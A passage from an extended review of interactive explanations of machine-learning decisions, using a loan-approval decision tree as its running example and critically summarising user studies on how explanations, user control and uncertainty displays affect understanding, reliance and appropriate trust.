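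This consistency has drawbacks. Each test in a tree of this kind is normally chosen to reduce the total error over all labels, so a short tree may skip a region that matters only to a less likely label. The estimates in a leaf need not add up to 1 and are not proper probabilities. Most importantly, the explanations agree because they all come from the same tree, so if it misdescribes the network, they will all be wrong.

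### How to read a contradiction

A contradiction between ante-hoc explanations suggests a problem with the model, as does a single absurd explanation. For example, a decision tree might approve applicants with savings between 2 and 5 thousand and refuse everybody else. One applicant would learn that more savings would have led to approval, and another that less would have. The contradiction is in the tree, so both applicants have good grounds to challenge it. Sokol and Flach acknowledge that readers can still misinterpret ante-hoc explanations. For example, features need to be on a common scale before readers compare a linear model's weights.

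A post-hoc explainer could produce the same two explanations because the model is strange or because the surrogate approximates it poorly. The next step depends on which is the cause.

| Conflicting explanations | Possible source | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| One model, read directly | The model's rules | Whether the bank can justify the rule |
| One model, two post-hoc methods | Different questions, chance, or an error in either method | Compare the reference points and settings, rerun both methods, then run the model on the disputed change |
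| Two models, each read directly | A difference between the models | Which model made the decision, and where else the two diverge |
| Two models, one post-hoc method | The models, the explainer, or both | Rerun the explainer on one model to see how much it varies without retraining |

These checks require access to the model, which the bank has but the applicant usually does not. Checking a disputed feature often takes only a few runs. If one method suggests that a higher income would help and another that it would hurt, the bank can raise the income on the application by one, two and five thousand and see how the model's output changes.

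## What users should be able to control

A bank can settle many disputes about an explanation by changing the application and running the model again. If applicants can do this themselves, they no longer depend on the bank to choose the right test. But many of the buttons and sliders in explainers don't change the content of the explanation.

### Changing the display, the explanation or the model

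Suppose the refused applicant sees a bar chart of the four Shapley values. Sorting the bars or hiding the short ones changes only the display, because the program has already computed the numbers. If the applicant asks for a counterfactual that leaves income unchanged, the program has to compute a new answer. If the applicant objects that loans should not count, and the bank changes its model in response, later applicants may get different decisions.

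Sokol and Flach call a tool with movable plots an interactive *system* and reserve the term interactive *explanation* for explanations whose content changes at the user's request. The distinction is less clear than they suggest. They class a tool by Krause and colleagues as only an interactive system, although it lets users change a person's details and see the new prediction, which answers the same "What if?" question that Glass-Box does.

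Users should be able to adjust the model in some applications but not in others. Kulesza and colleagues built an email sorter that shows which words count for and against each category and lets users who disagree adjust the weights. This is sensible for one's own mail, since a bad adjustment harms nobody else. Loan applicants should not have the same control, because they could use it to approve their own loans.

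Applicants need to know whether they can change the decision or only the explanation. Someone who tells an explainer to leave out income may believe that the bank will now ignore it, when only the explanation has changed. But if the bank has recorded the wrong income, the correction should reach its records and lead to a new decision. The visitors who complained that they could not argue with Glass-Box wanted to influence the decision, and control over the explanation does not let them do that.

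Within the explanation itself, a user could control several things:

| Controlled by the user | Example of a request | What the explainer then does |
|---|---|---|
| Features | "Leave my income out" | Searches only for changes to loans, savings and age |
| Scope | "Is this true of everybody with two loans?" | Checks a group of applicants, or the whole tree |
| Detail | "Just the main reason, please" | Shortens the answer or drops the exact amounts |
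| Family | "How much did each feature count?" | Switches from a contrast to an association |

For images, the user could also redraw the regions that the explanation refers to. Not all of this requires a conversation. Sokol and Flach describe a framework by Schneider and Handali that distinguishes one-step from multi-step personalisation. An applicant could tick "I can't change my income" on a form, and a program without dialogue could apply that constraint. A conversation is better when people discover what they want to exclude only after hearing the first answer.

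### Glass-Box's questions as a search

Glass-Box users can ask "Why?", "Why despite?" and "Why given?". "Why despite income?" asks for a counterfactual that does not change income, and "Why given savings?" for one that does change savings. To make these questions exact, let f be the model and x the applicant's details. Let C be a set of features and v the new values for them, and write x[C ← v] for the application after those changes. G is the set of features that the user demands and D the set that the user excludes. The explainer looks for the smallest C, with suitable values v, that meets four conditions:

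1. f(x[C ← v]) = approve.
2. Every change is needed, so f refuses again if any of the changes are taken back.
3. G ⊆ C (the answer contains everything the user demands).
4. C ∩ D = ∅ (the answer contains nothing the user excludes).

A plain "Why?" leaves G and D empty. For the refused applicant, with an income of 36 thousand, 2 loans, savings of 500 and an age of 24, the search gives these results:

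| Question | Demanded (G) | Excluded (D) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why? | – | – | An income of 38 thousand, or one loan |
| Why despite income? | – | Income | One loan |
| Why despite income and loans? | – | Income, loans | Savings of 2,000 together with an age above 25 |
| Why given savings? | Savings | – | Savings of 2,000 together with an age above 25 |
| Why given income and loans? | Income, loans | – | None, because either change is enough alone |
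| Why given age, despite savings? | Age | Savings | None, because age alone changes nothing |

The second condition matters most when the user demands a feature. Without it, "Why given savings?" could return an income of 38,000 together with savings of 2,000. This answer changes two features, like the correct one, and leads to approval, but the change in savings contributes nothing. Of the 16 possible sets of features, 13 can reverse the refusal, and only 3 of those contain no unnecessary change.

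If the user repeats a question, Glass-Box gives the next shortest answer, and it tells the user when there are no more. It measures length by the number of features, which is a poor measure of effort. Paying off a loan and earning another 2 thousand a year count as one change each, and a program cannot determine which is easier for a particular person. This is the best argument for letting users set the limits. Otherwise, as Sokol and Flach point out, the designer has to work out in advance what each user knows and wants.

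In a "What if?" question, the user rather than the program chooses C and v, and the program returns f(x[C ← v]), which takes a single run of the model. Users can also ask "What if?" about a counterfactual that Glass-Box has just offered, which is a good way to find out how widely an explanation applies. For example, an applicant who is told that one loan would bring approval can ask whether this would still hold with an income of 30 thousand, and for this tree it would.

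However, the user has to think of the right change. An applicant who asks first about savings of 5,000 and then about an age of 30 gets a refusal both times, and may conclude that neither feature matters. If the applicant asks "Why despite income and loans?" instead, the program does the searching and finds savings and age together.

Glass-Box uses the same kind of search to answer "Is the decision fair?" The designers mark certain features, or combinations of them, as protected, and the device reports unfair treatment if it finds a counterfactual that depends on one. If age is protected, the answer for the refused applicant depends on whether the definition includes counterfactuals that change age along with other features, because changing age alone has no effect but changing age and savings together reverses the decision. A report of no unfair treatment would be weak evidence of fairness,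 because the model may rely on proxies for age.

### Undoing steps, keeping preferences and stating limits

Sokol and Flach want users to be able to reverse any action that affects the explainer's internal state. This is harder when a program keeps track of earlier answers to avoid repeating them, as Glass-Box does. Suppose the applicant asks "Why?", is told about income, excludes income and then withdraws the exclusion. If the program restores only the list of exclusions, income still counts as an answer already given, and the next "Why?" will skip it. To undo the exclusion fully, the program must also restore the history of answers.

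They also want the system to respect a user's preferences, which conflicts with keeping answers short. Glass-Box often repeated the user's conditions to confirm that it had understood them, and the result was sometimes what its designers call a long "monologue". A shorter form of the repetition is still worth keeping, because a user who has forgotten that they excluded income may read "With one loan, approval", which is true, as the only way to get the loan.

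When a request has no answer, the program should report that no such counterfactual exists, rather than quietly drop a condition and answer anyway. Each of the four features can be demanded, excluded or left open, which makes 3⁴ = 81 possible questions about the refusal, and 40 of them have no answer. Reporting this is still informative. For example, an applicant who learns that no change to savings alone would help can stop saving for this purpose.

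When Glass-Box could not respond, it said "I cannot help you with this query", and some of the people who tried it were sceptical of this reply. The reply could mean that the device had misheard, that it does not handle that kind of question, or that the search had shown that no answer exists. The user learns something about the bank's model only in the last case, so the explainer should use different wording for it. The explainer should also tell users beforehand which parts of the explanation they can change.

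### What people did with interactive explanations

Early studies showed that letting people experiment with a model can help them understand it. *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 199 people online studied a model that sorted applicants to a graduate school into four groups, from strong reject to strong accept. Some could change an applicant's 15 attributes and see the resulting decision, while others could only browse fixed profiles. The researchers separately varied whether a bar chart showed how the attributes added up to the decision.

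The participants who could change attributes did better on a quiz about the model and felt they understood it better, but they took longer. The bar chart improved only the quiz results. Neither the interface nor a better understanding affected trust. The model was linear, so an extra point on a test added the same amount to the score whatever the rest of the profile was. People can learn such a model by changing one attribute at a time. That approach fails on the loan tree, where savings matter only in combination with age.

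Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, watched how people go about it. Their 24 participants, some of them experts in birds or in machine learning, looked at explanations of a program that identifies birds in photographs. There were three types of explanation: heatmaps, lists of concepts such as "wings", and similar patches from other pictures. Each came in a static version and three interactive ones:

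- *Filtering* had a slider that hid or showed parts of the explanation according to their importance.
- *Overlays* named a part of the bird, or marked its position, when the user pointed at it.
- *Counterfactuals* had six menus for editing the bird, for example by making a red wing blue, after which the prediction and the explanation could change.

Participants preferred overlays to static explanations (p < .01) and to counterfactuals (p = .02). Twelve said that filtering made the explanations less overwhelming, and twelve found the counterfactuals overwhelming. Six menus with two options each produced 64 possible birds, and several parts of the explanation could change at once. In 61 of the 72 trials with counterfactuals, participants made one edit at a time and returned each menu to its original setting before trying another, which is good evidence that people undo changes when they can.

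Yet 20 of the 24 found the counterfactuals useful for understanding the program's reasoning in general, and six used them to clear up a misunderstanding of the static version. This broader understanding did not help with the task, which was only to identify the most and least important parts of the bird, and a slider sorted by importance shows those immediately. The researchers had also mocked up the explanations by hand, and participants had about two minutes for each. Participants' ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly between versions. The study is therefore much better evidence of what people find comfortable to use than of what they learn.

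Panigrahi and colleagues suggest that designers might limit users to one edit at a time, so that the effect of each is clear. For the loan tree this would be a mistake, because an applicant who couldn't change savings and age together would never discover that the combination leads to approval. A program could start with single edits and point out pairs of edits that change the decision only when made together.

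### Explainers that hold a conversation

In half-hour interviews for *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues, 2022), almost all of the 26 professionals wanted some form of dialogue with explainers (the article gives the number as both 24 and 25). They were 14 doctors who also do research and 12 policy researchers, and all had used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their work. Twenty-four disliked being unable to follow up on an explanation, and 24 disliked not knowing how accurate it was.

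Seventeen of the users interviewed wanted to choose the question and let the system choose the explanation method, which suggests that more control is not always better. Their preference is understandable, as only 11 of them said they knew in detail how LIME works, and none knew this about any other method. The interviews are evidence of what users want, which may not improve their decisions.

*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes such a tool, built by several of the same researchers. It uses a language model only to translate the user's question into a formal command. An ordinary program runs the command and puts the results into a prepared sentence, so the language model cannot invent the numbers. For example, when a user asks what would happen to patients over 30 if their body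 mass index rose by 10, the program selects those patients, raises their index and runs the diabetes model again. It then reports that the share predicted to have diabetes rises from 53.2% to 69.9%.

TalkToModel can still translate a question into the wrong command. On test questions about three data sets, its best version produced exactly the intended command between 63.5% and 76.8% of the time. For questions that needed a combination of operations absent from its training examples, the range was 24.1% to 51.2%. The system permits only valid commands, so a misinterpreted question will often get a correct answer to a different question. Its answers begin by restating the group and the change they refer to, which gives an attentive user a chance to notice the error.

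In the trial, 45 healthcare workers and 13 people with graduate-level training in machine learning each answered ten multiple-choice questions about the diabetes model, five with TalkToModel and five with a popular dashboard.

| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers: questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Healthcare workers: correct, of those answered | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Machine-learning group: questions answered | 73.8% | 93.9% |
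| Machine-learning group: correct, of those answered | 62.5% | 100% |
| Median time per question | 158.8 seconds | 76.3 seconds |

The healthcare workers answered about 79% of the questions correctly with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard, counting unanswered questions as failures. Much of this difference comes from navigation. Nearly half of their mistakes on the dashboard were on two questions about the most important features for a single patient, which required opening the right tab, selecting the patient and sorting the features. The trial shows that asking is faster than searching through menus. Participants could look up every answer with either tool, including how many people the model had correctly predicted not to have diabetes. They did not have to decide whether to trust a prediction whose outcome was unknown.

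*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people can tell a model's good advice from its bad advice, with much less encouraging results. Its 306 participants judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. After deciding alone, they saw the recommendation of a model that was right 70% of the time, and could then change their decision. One group got no explanations, and another had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation. Two groups got the same explanations through a conversation with fixed options. In one of these, the program steered the conversation towards the three features that the participant had named as most important. The last group could type any question to an assistant built on GPT-4, which chose among the same five methods and put the results into words.

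| Group | Average time | Accepted correct advice after a wrong first answer | Kept a correct first answer against wrong advice | Final decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 22 minutes | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 34 minutes | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Conversation with fixed options | 52 minutes | 60% | 23% | 67% |
| The same, steered to the user's own criteria | 45 minutes | 52% | 26% | 64% |
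| GPT-4 assistant | 62 minutes | 48% | 11% | 63% |

When the model was wrong, every group with explanations was significantly worse at keeping a correct answer than the group without them, and the GPT-4 group was also significantly worse than the dashboard group. The differences in final accuracy were not significant (p = .059). Participants with an explainer mostly followed the model more, whether it was right or wrong. This did not lower accuracy on average in this experiment, because always following the model would have scored 70%, better than any group. But a bank that employs people to check a model wants them to catch its mistakes, and participants with explanations were worse at that.

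In the study's abstract, He and colleagues claim that conversation improved understanding and trust compared with the dashboard, but their tests found no significant difference in either. The GPT-4 group did worse than the other groups with explanations on a measure of how well people's top three features matched the model's. The researchers added this group after registering their plan for the experiment, so the result needs to be replicated. GPT-4 is also an old model now. Each participant saw only a few wrong recommendations, so the individual rates are coarse.

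The two trials are compatible. TalkToModel helped people look up facts about a model, but such facts are not enough to tell whether the model is right about a new case, and a fluent explanation of a wrong prediction can make the prediction more convincing. He and colleagues suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people believe they understand something better than they do. Their experiment did not measure this directly, but the illusion would explain why people who spent an hour with the most fluent assistant resisted bad advice the least.

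One small study seems to favour interactive explanations but deserves little weight. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025) reports average trust of 4.22 out of 5 with interactive explanations and 2.98 with no explanation. The 15 participants were split into four groups, so each average comes from about four people. The paper claims that this was enough to detect a medium-sized effect, but doing so with four groups would normally take well over a hundred people. It also gives the number of loan cases as 5 in one place and 15 per model in another. Even if the figures are right, they measure self-reported trust, and participants apparently also became more accepting of the deliberately bad model when they could question it.

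None of the larger trials tested the kind of control Sokol and Flach have in mind. Participants could choose a feature to plot or change an applicant's details, but neither the counterfactual command in TalkToModel nor the counterfactual option in the loan experiment let them list features to leave out. The only evidence for "Why despite?" and "Why given?" is still the few informal comments on Glass-Box.

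### Users who look for the reason they expected

An applicant convinced the bank discriminates by age can ask "Why given age?" and be told that savings of 2,000 and an age above 25 would have led to approval. The answer is true, but it involves two changes, and the applicant may never learn that a single loan made the difference. Panigrahi and colleagues warn that people might keep editing an image until the explanation fits what they already believed, but they did not measure whether anyone did this.

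Some older evidence supports the worry. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, ran large randomised experiments on three prediction tasks, including cases unlike those the model had learned from. Interactive explanations led people to rate the model's help as more useful, but improved their performance only to a limited extent and may have reinforced their biases. By contrast, in the loan experiment of He and colleagues, steering the conversation towards people's own criteria made no significant difference to trust or reliance. That experiment tests the worry only partially, because the steering was meant to confront people with the model's reasons.

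How much harm steering can do depends on the kind of explanation. With counterfactuals that the program has checked against the model, the user can only choose among true statements, and the refused applicant has just three to choose from. Attributions are easier to steer because Shapley values depend heavily on the reference applicant. A user who can pick that applicant can decide in advance which feature to blame and then pick one who produces that result, and a bank could do the same.

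An explainer can reduce the risk by always showing an unrestricted answer first, then mentioning what the user's conditions leave out, as in, "Two shorter explanations use features you excluded." For attributions, the explainer should keep the reference applicant fixed unless the user gives a reason to compare with someone else, such as a sister whom the bank approved.

### Different explanations of one decision

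Two applicants with identical details can get different explanations because one excluded income from theirs and the other did not. This seems to violate the requirement that an explanation stay the same when nothing relevant has changed. Glass-Box fails this requirement even for a single user, since it is designed to give a different answer when the user asks "Why?" a second time.

The conflict between stability and control mostly disappears if the question counts as part of the input. A stable explainer then has to give the same answer whenever the applicant, the model, the demanded and excluded features, and the earlier answers are the same. A program can test this by replaying a conversation from a record of the user's choices. The record would add only a few lines to the explanation's provenance: the question, G, D, and the answers already given. The record would also let a second person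 see that "with one loan, approval" answered "Why despite income?" rather than "Why?".

If an explainer accepts free text, the record has to include both the user's words and the command the program ran. Otherwise nobody can tell whether two answers differ because the users wanted different things or because the language model turned one request into the wrong command.

When the program chooses the explanation method, two applicants who ask the same question can get numbers from different methods, which measure different things. TalkToModel, for example, runs LIME with four neighbourhood widths and also estimates Shapley values by sampling. It then makes small random changes to the features that each explanation ranks highest, and picks the explanation for which these changes affect the prediction most. Slack and colleagues adopted this rule to spare users a choice that few are equipped to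 make, and it probably does. But the answer should state which method it used, and anyone comparing two applicants should use the same method for both.

Even with a record, an applicant who knows to ask a second question gets more options than one who accepts the first answer. A bank can offer everybody the same starting explanation and a complete list of counterfactuals on request. This is easy for the loan tree, which has three, but much harder for a model with a hundred features.

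### What many questions reveal about the model

Each counterfactual from a decision tree reveals an exact threshold. Sokol and Flach warn that someone who can ask the explainer unlimited questions could therefore eventually reconstruct the model, then copy it or find ways to game it. Explanations from a surrogate are less risky because they do not come directly from the model, but a very accurate surrogate reveals nearly as much.

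User control increases the model's exposure, because each new condition a user sets can reveal another part of it. The loan tree is so small that the refused applicant's three counterfactuals contain all of its thresholds. Any one applicant would learn only a little about a large model, and the danger comes from people who ask about many invented cases. A bank could therefore let applicants ask freely about their own application, limit questions about other cases, and give auditors full access.

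Sokol and Flach suggest limiting how many questions users can ask if the bank has no reason to trust them. A low limit would hurt honest users too. If the refused applicant could ask only two questions, the answers would cover income and loans, and someone who couldn't change either would never learn about savings and age.

They suggest using vaguer wording, which made users more satisfied in research they cite, or adding random noise to the thresholds. Noise is the worse choice because it can make a true explanation false. If a tree's income threshold is 38 thousand and an applicant is told 37 thousand, the applicant can reach that figure and be refused again. Rounding in the safe direction, which here is up, avoids this. "An income of 40 thousand would be enough" is true, hides the exact threshold and still gives the applicant a number to aim for, although that number is 2 thousand higher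 than necessary.

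## Telling users how far an explanation can vary, and what this does to trust

Sokol and Flach want users always to be told how much an explanation can change when nothing relevant has changed, and how the change would show in the output. They think trust is at stake whenever chance or the passage of time can alter the explanation of the same event. For example, "An income of 40 thousand would be enough" stays true however often the bank checks it against the decision tree, but a list of attributions from LIME may come out differently next week, and the applicant who receives it cannot know this.

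It is easy to overlook that users need to know which parts of an explanation might change, as well as how much. If applicants are told "This explanation is 78% stable", they cannot tell whether the order of the reasons, the size of a number or the items on the list might change. Someone about to pay off a loan needs to know whether loans could drop off the list, but has little use for knowing that 0.10 might have been 0.12.

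A general warning may have little effect. Glass-Box users applied its explanations to similar cases even though Sokol and Flach had warned them beforehand, which suggests attaching the caution to each explanation. Sokol and Flach offer a template for telling users that an explanation also holds for cases that differ from theirs in only one feature, as long as that feature stays within a given range. For the refused applicant it could read: "With one loan instead of two, you would have been approved. The same is true of anyone with your loans, savings and age who earns less than 38 thousand."

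### Unsure decisions and unsure explanations

A prediction can be uncertain even when its explanation is stable. Suppose a decision tree refuses applicants who reach a leaf where 11 of the 20 past borrowers defaulted. The estimated risk is 55%, so the refusal is only narrowly supported, but the applicant's path through the tree is the same every time. Conversely, a neural network may estimate the risk at 97% while LIME, run with few altered copies of the applicant's data, keeps changing the order of the reasons. If the bank prints "97%" above that list, the applicant will probably assume the figure applies to the reasons too.

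Some methods explain the uncertainty of the prediction itself. Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, train an extra network that tries to reconstruct a patient's details from the model's internal summary of them. Their measure of uncertainty is

σ = ω₁|x₁ − x̂₁| + ω₂|x₂ − x̂₂| + … + ωₘ|xₘ − x̂ₘ|

where x̂ⱼ is the reconstructed value of feature j and ωⱼ is that feature's share of the attributions for the prediction. A poor reconstruction suggests that the patient is unlike the training cases, and the weights make this count most for features that matter to the prediction. In their example, a model wrongly predicts lung cancer for a 71-year-old man, with a total uncertainty of 0.916. The feature "smoker" accounts for 0.48 of it. An oncologist who saw this remarked that a yes or no was insufficient and that one must know how much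 the man smokes.

That answer is useful because it tells the doctor what to find out next. But the attribution method that produces the weights averages over sampled training cases, so the explanation of the uncertainty can itself vary with the sample, and a table of contributions doesn't show this.

A bank should therefore tell applicants separately about uncertainty in the model's decision and uncertainty in the order of the reasons given for it. The first is a reason to ask for a human review, while the second is a reason to ask for a longer computation or a different kind of explanation.

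### Four ways to tell the refused applicant

Suppose the bank explains the refusal with LIME and 4,000 altered copies, as in the earlier example. Income ranks first in every run, and open loans rank second, ahead of savings, in 76% of them.

| Form of disclosure | What the applicant reads | What it costs the reader |
|---|---|---|
| An interval around each attribution | "Open loans 0.10 (0.04 to 0.16), savings 0.07 (0.01 to 0.13)" | Has to know what the range covers, and has to work out what it implies for the order |
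| A sentence about what persists | "We computed this 100 times. Income always came first. Loans came second 76 times and savings 24 times" | Takes little reading, but invites confusion with the chance of getting the loan |
| Explanations side by side | One list with loans second, another with savings second | Doubles the reading and leaves the reader to reconcile the lists |
| Silence about the unstable part | "Your income was the main reason" | Loses information without knowing it |

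Intervals give the most information but are the hardest to use. Readers tend to treat overlapping ranges as a tie, which can be a mistake. If the bank used enough copies to cut each margin to 0.02, the ranges would be 0.08 to 0.12 and 0.05 to 0.09. These overlap, yet savings would rank higher in only about 2% of runs. As with BayesLIME, a narrow range does not show that the explanation describes the model well.

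The sentence suits most applicants better because it names what could change. But an applicant will read its number as the bank's confidence that loans mattered, when it mostly reflects how much computing the bank used. More copies would raise the number for the same applicant and the same model. A plainer version avoids this problem: "Income always came first. We could not settle whether loans or savings came second."

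Showing explanations side by side makes sense when they come from different models or answer different questions. For example, an auditor can compare the income model's explanation with the savings model's to learn whether the bank's reasons depend on its choice of model. When the two explanations come from two runs of the same sampling program, the applicant has to average them by eye, which the program could have done much better.

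The bank's short explanation leaves out loans without saying why, so the applicant doesn't learn that paying off one loan would have brought approval, even though everything in it is true and stable. The applicant also can't tell whether loans are missing because they made no difference or because the bank failed to rank them.

The bank can often avoid the choice. A counterfactual that it has checked by running the model needs no interval, because the model gives the same loan decision in every run. It makes sense to remove the variation that can easily be removed and disclose the rest.

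### Trust, reliance and appropriate trust

*Missing Pieces* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a common definition of trust as a person's willingness to be vulnerable to what a system does, expecting it to perform a task that matters to them. Trust in this sense is an attitude, while reliance and compliance are behaviours. *Reliance* is letting the system recommend something, and *compliance* is doing what it recommends. A loan officer who consults the model on every application but overrules it half the time relies on it without always complying. Many studies call both behaviours "reliance".

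More trust is better only if the system deserves it. *Appropriate trust* means relying on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. Measuring it requires two numbers: a, the share of correct outputs that people accept, and b, the share of wrong outputs that they accept. An explanation that helps people judge outputs widens the gap a − b, while one that is merely persuasive raises both numbers.

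Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, work with a related quantity called *false trust*, the share of accepted outputs that are in fact wrong. If the system is right a fraction r of the time, then

false trust = (1 − r)b / [ra + (1 − r)b]

Suppose a user accepts 75% of correct outputs and 54% of wrong ones. If half of all outputs are correct, the user's false trust, meaning the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, is 42%. If 90% are correct, it falls to 7%, though the user is no better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones. A vendor can therefore reduce false trust by improving the model without fixing a bad explanation.

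No questionnaire can provide *a* or *b*. An average trust rating of 4 out of 5 is too high if the model is poor and may be too low if it is excellent.

### From the properties to trust, step by step

The case for building explainers with the listed properties, if the aim is trust that people are right to have, depends on a chain of three claims:

1. Explanations that are readable, traceable, suited to the question, stable and open to steering let people understand why a model decided as it did.
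2. People who understand the model's reasons can judge whether its decision is right.
3. People who can judge this rely on the model when it is right and ignore it when it is wrong.

The first claim is plausible, and the quiz scores of people who could experiment with the admissions model give it some support. But researchers often measure whether people *feel* that they understand. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven explanation plots from published sources, including a LIME chart for heart-attack risk and a heatmap of a circuit board. Each person saw every plot once alone and once with an accompanying text about it by GPT-5.6 Sol. With the text, agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01.

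The effect on the ratings looks reliable. The researchers registered their plan in advance, the effect was positive for all seven plots, and an earlier round with 63 other people and an older model gave a similar result. Only 75 of the 128 participants passed all the attention checks, but their ratings rose by about as much as those of the whole group. People who seldom used explanation tools gained the most.

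In the study, nearly all of the rise in trust (0.24 of 0.26 points) went together with the rise in perceived understanding, which is also consistent with the whole chain. As Truss and colleagues note, this does not establish a causal mechanism, because they did not manipulate understanding separately. A reader impressed by a text may rate both statements higher.

The researchers also told GPT-5.6 Sol to include in its texts any accuracy improvements from the source studies and to finish with the benefits for users. The text about the circuit board therefore reported that heatmaps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. A reader could well trust the prediction more after reading that, without having understood the heatmap. The two ratings did not test whether anybody could read the plots, and the experiment did not compare right predictions with wrong ones, so it is unclear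 whether the extra trust was deserved.

The second claim fails even for people who understand the rule perfectly. A loan officer can follow every test in the tree and still not know whether this applicant would repay. In the invented records with steady and unsteady jobs, 20% of borrowers with two loans defaulted, so most people refused for having two loans would have repaid. The officer can catch a wrong refusal only by knowing something the tree does not use, such as that the second loan is a duplicate entry. An explanation helps if it directs the officer to a fact he or she can check.

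The third claim is about behaviour, and ratings cannot test it.

### What displays of uncertainty did to trust

The studies that follow showed people the uncertainty of predictions, or arguments for and against an answer. None showed people how far an explanation itself could vary, so the findings apply to Sokol and Flach's demand only by analogy.

Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, had 196 people rate programs that recognise handwritten digits. One hundred saw a map of the whole data set that marked the points where a program was uncertain or easy to fool, along with examples of digits marked as certain or uncertain. This group compared two programs with identical accuracy figures and trusted the one with fewer uncertain points more. On a six-point scale where lower numbers mean more trust, they rated it 2.91 and the other 3.51,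 a medium-sized difference.

Newen and colleagues count this as trust calibration, but the evidence is weak because the two displays also differed in whether the digits marked "uncertain" looked badly written. When asked what had decided their judgement, 36 people named the number of uncertain points and 29 named the examples. Those who went by the number would have been just as pleased with a program that hid its uncertainty. If applicants judge explanations in the same way, a bank that admits its explanations vary will look worse than a competitor whose explanations vary as much but that doesn't say so.

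The map did not raise people's ratings of satisfaction or trust above those for plain accuracy figures. It may have slightly raised their ratings of mistrust, and the article calls that difference significant although p = .070.

In a field study, Chen and colleagues gave 51 drivers for services such as Uber and DoorDash a tool that recommended working hours and estimated earnings, and asked them to use it on seven days. Thirty-three finished. The tool had four versions. The first showed a single estimate for the week, and the second showed an estimate for each day. The third added a pessimistic and an optimistic figure, taken from the 10th and 90th percentiles of past earnings. The fourth gave the same ranges in more cautious wording, describing them as what "a driver following this schedule" would earn on average.

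Before anyone had used the tool, trust was higher with ranges than with the single estimate (4.18 against 3.34 out of 5, p = .028), although the researchers had expected ranges to lower trust by making errors visible. The cautious wording removed almost all of this gain, bringing trust to 3.37. By the end of the study, trust did not differ significantly between the versions.

Reliance was higher with daily estimates and with cautiously worded ranges than with the single estimate (p = .037 and .041), although trust was no higher. However, Chen and colleagues counted drivers as relying on the tool if they intended to use it at least as much the next day and then returned to fill in the next survey. This measure is partly behavioural, but it shows whether drivers kept using the tool, not whether they worked the hours it recommended. With about a dozen drivers per version and six possible pairs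 to compare, p-values near .04 are also fragile. The study is good evidence that continued use can differ between versions even when trust ratings don't, but it is poor evidence for any particular wording.

Of the four interviewed drivers who had seen a range, three paid more attention to the optimistic figure than to the average, at least to some extent. One lost trust largely because the pessimistic figure seemed too low, and two found it hard to believe that any driver could earn so little. An applicant who sees "savings 0.01 to 0.13" may likewise pick the end that fits what they already believed.

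Drivers also trusted the tool more on days when they thought they had earned at least what it predicted. They could compare the estimate with their earnings every evening, but a refused applicant almost never has anything to compare an explanation with.

Wang and colleagues tried their method on five medical experts, each of whom answered nine questions about pictures of blood cells. The experts first saw the model's prediction with an uncertainty score, and agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Nobody answered without the scores, so we can't tell whether the scores helped. The experts then saw which parts of the picture the uncertainty came from, and reported whether their confidence had changed. Their confidence tended to move in the right direction when the score had been a good guide (low for correct predictions, high for wrong ones).

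When the model was wrong but its uncertainty score was low, the effect was mixed. In 4 of the 15 responses, confidence in the wrong prediction went up, each time because the explanation matched the expert's own sources of uncertainty. An explanation that agrees with what a reader already thinks can evidently make a mistake more convincing. A sample of five people is too small to show how often that happens, or to support the abstract's claim that the method improves trust in general.

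### When people had to judge the answers

Palod and colleagues did measure behaviour. They recruited 125 high-school graduates, 25 for each of five conditions, and gave them eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Participants knew enough to follow an argument but mostly could not solve the problems. They saw an answer to each problem from the language model DeepSeek R1, judged whether it was right, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. The researchers chose the problems so that exactly half the answers were wrong.

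| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers (a) | Accepted wrong answers (b) | Gap (a − b) | Called the explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | – |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 83.0% |
| A summary of R1's written reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 64.0% |
| R1's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 56.5% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 72.4% |

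The article claims more than these numbers support. False trust was highest with no explanation, at 47.3%, yet the introduction reports that explanations significantly increased it compared with no explanation. The abstract calls the two-sided version the only one that genuinely improved people's ability to tell right from wrong answers, but the full reasoning produced the same gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers. It raised acceptance of right answers and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Only the one-sided argument made people accept more wrong answers, and the increase was just 4 percentage points or so.

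People accepted wrong answers least often with the two-sided version, 7 points below the condition without explanations. However, each percentage in those two columns comes from about 100 judgements, so the difference between two of them has a standard error of roughly 7 points even if every judgement is independent. The difference between gaps of 6 and 21 points is about one and a half standard errors. The tables give no significance tests, and the results are suggestive at best.

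Participants also rated how familiar each problem was. The cells show the share of correct judgements, with false trust in brackets.

| Shown with the answer | "I know the answer immediately" | Might solve it given more time | Cannot solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.0% (29.2%) | 47.4% (51.0%) | 46.7% (54.3%) |
| One-sided argument | 76.9% (33.3%) | 61.0% (37.3%) | 51.2% (53.6%) |
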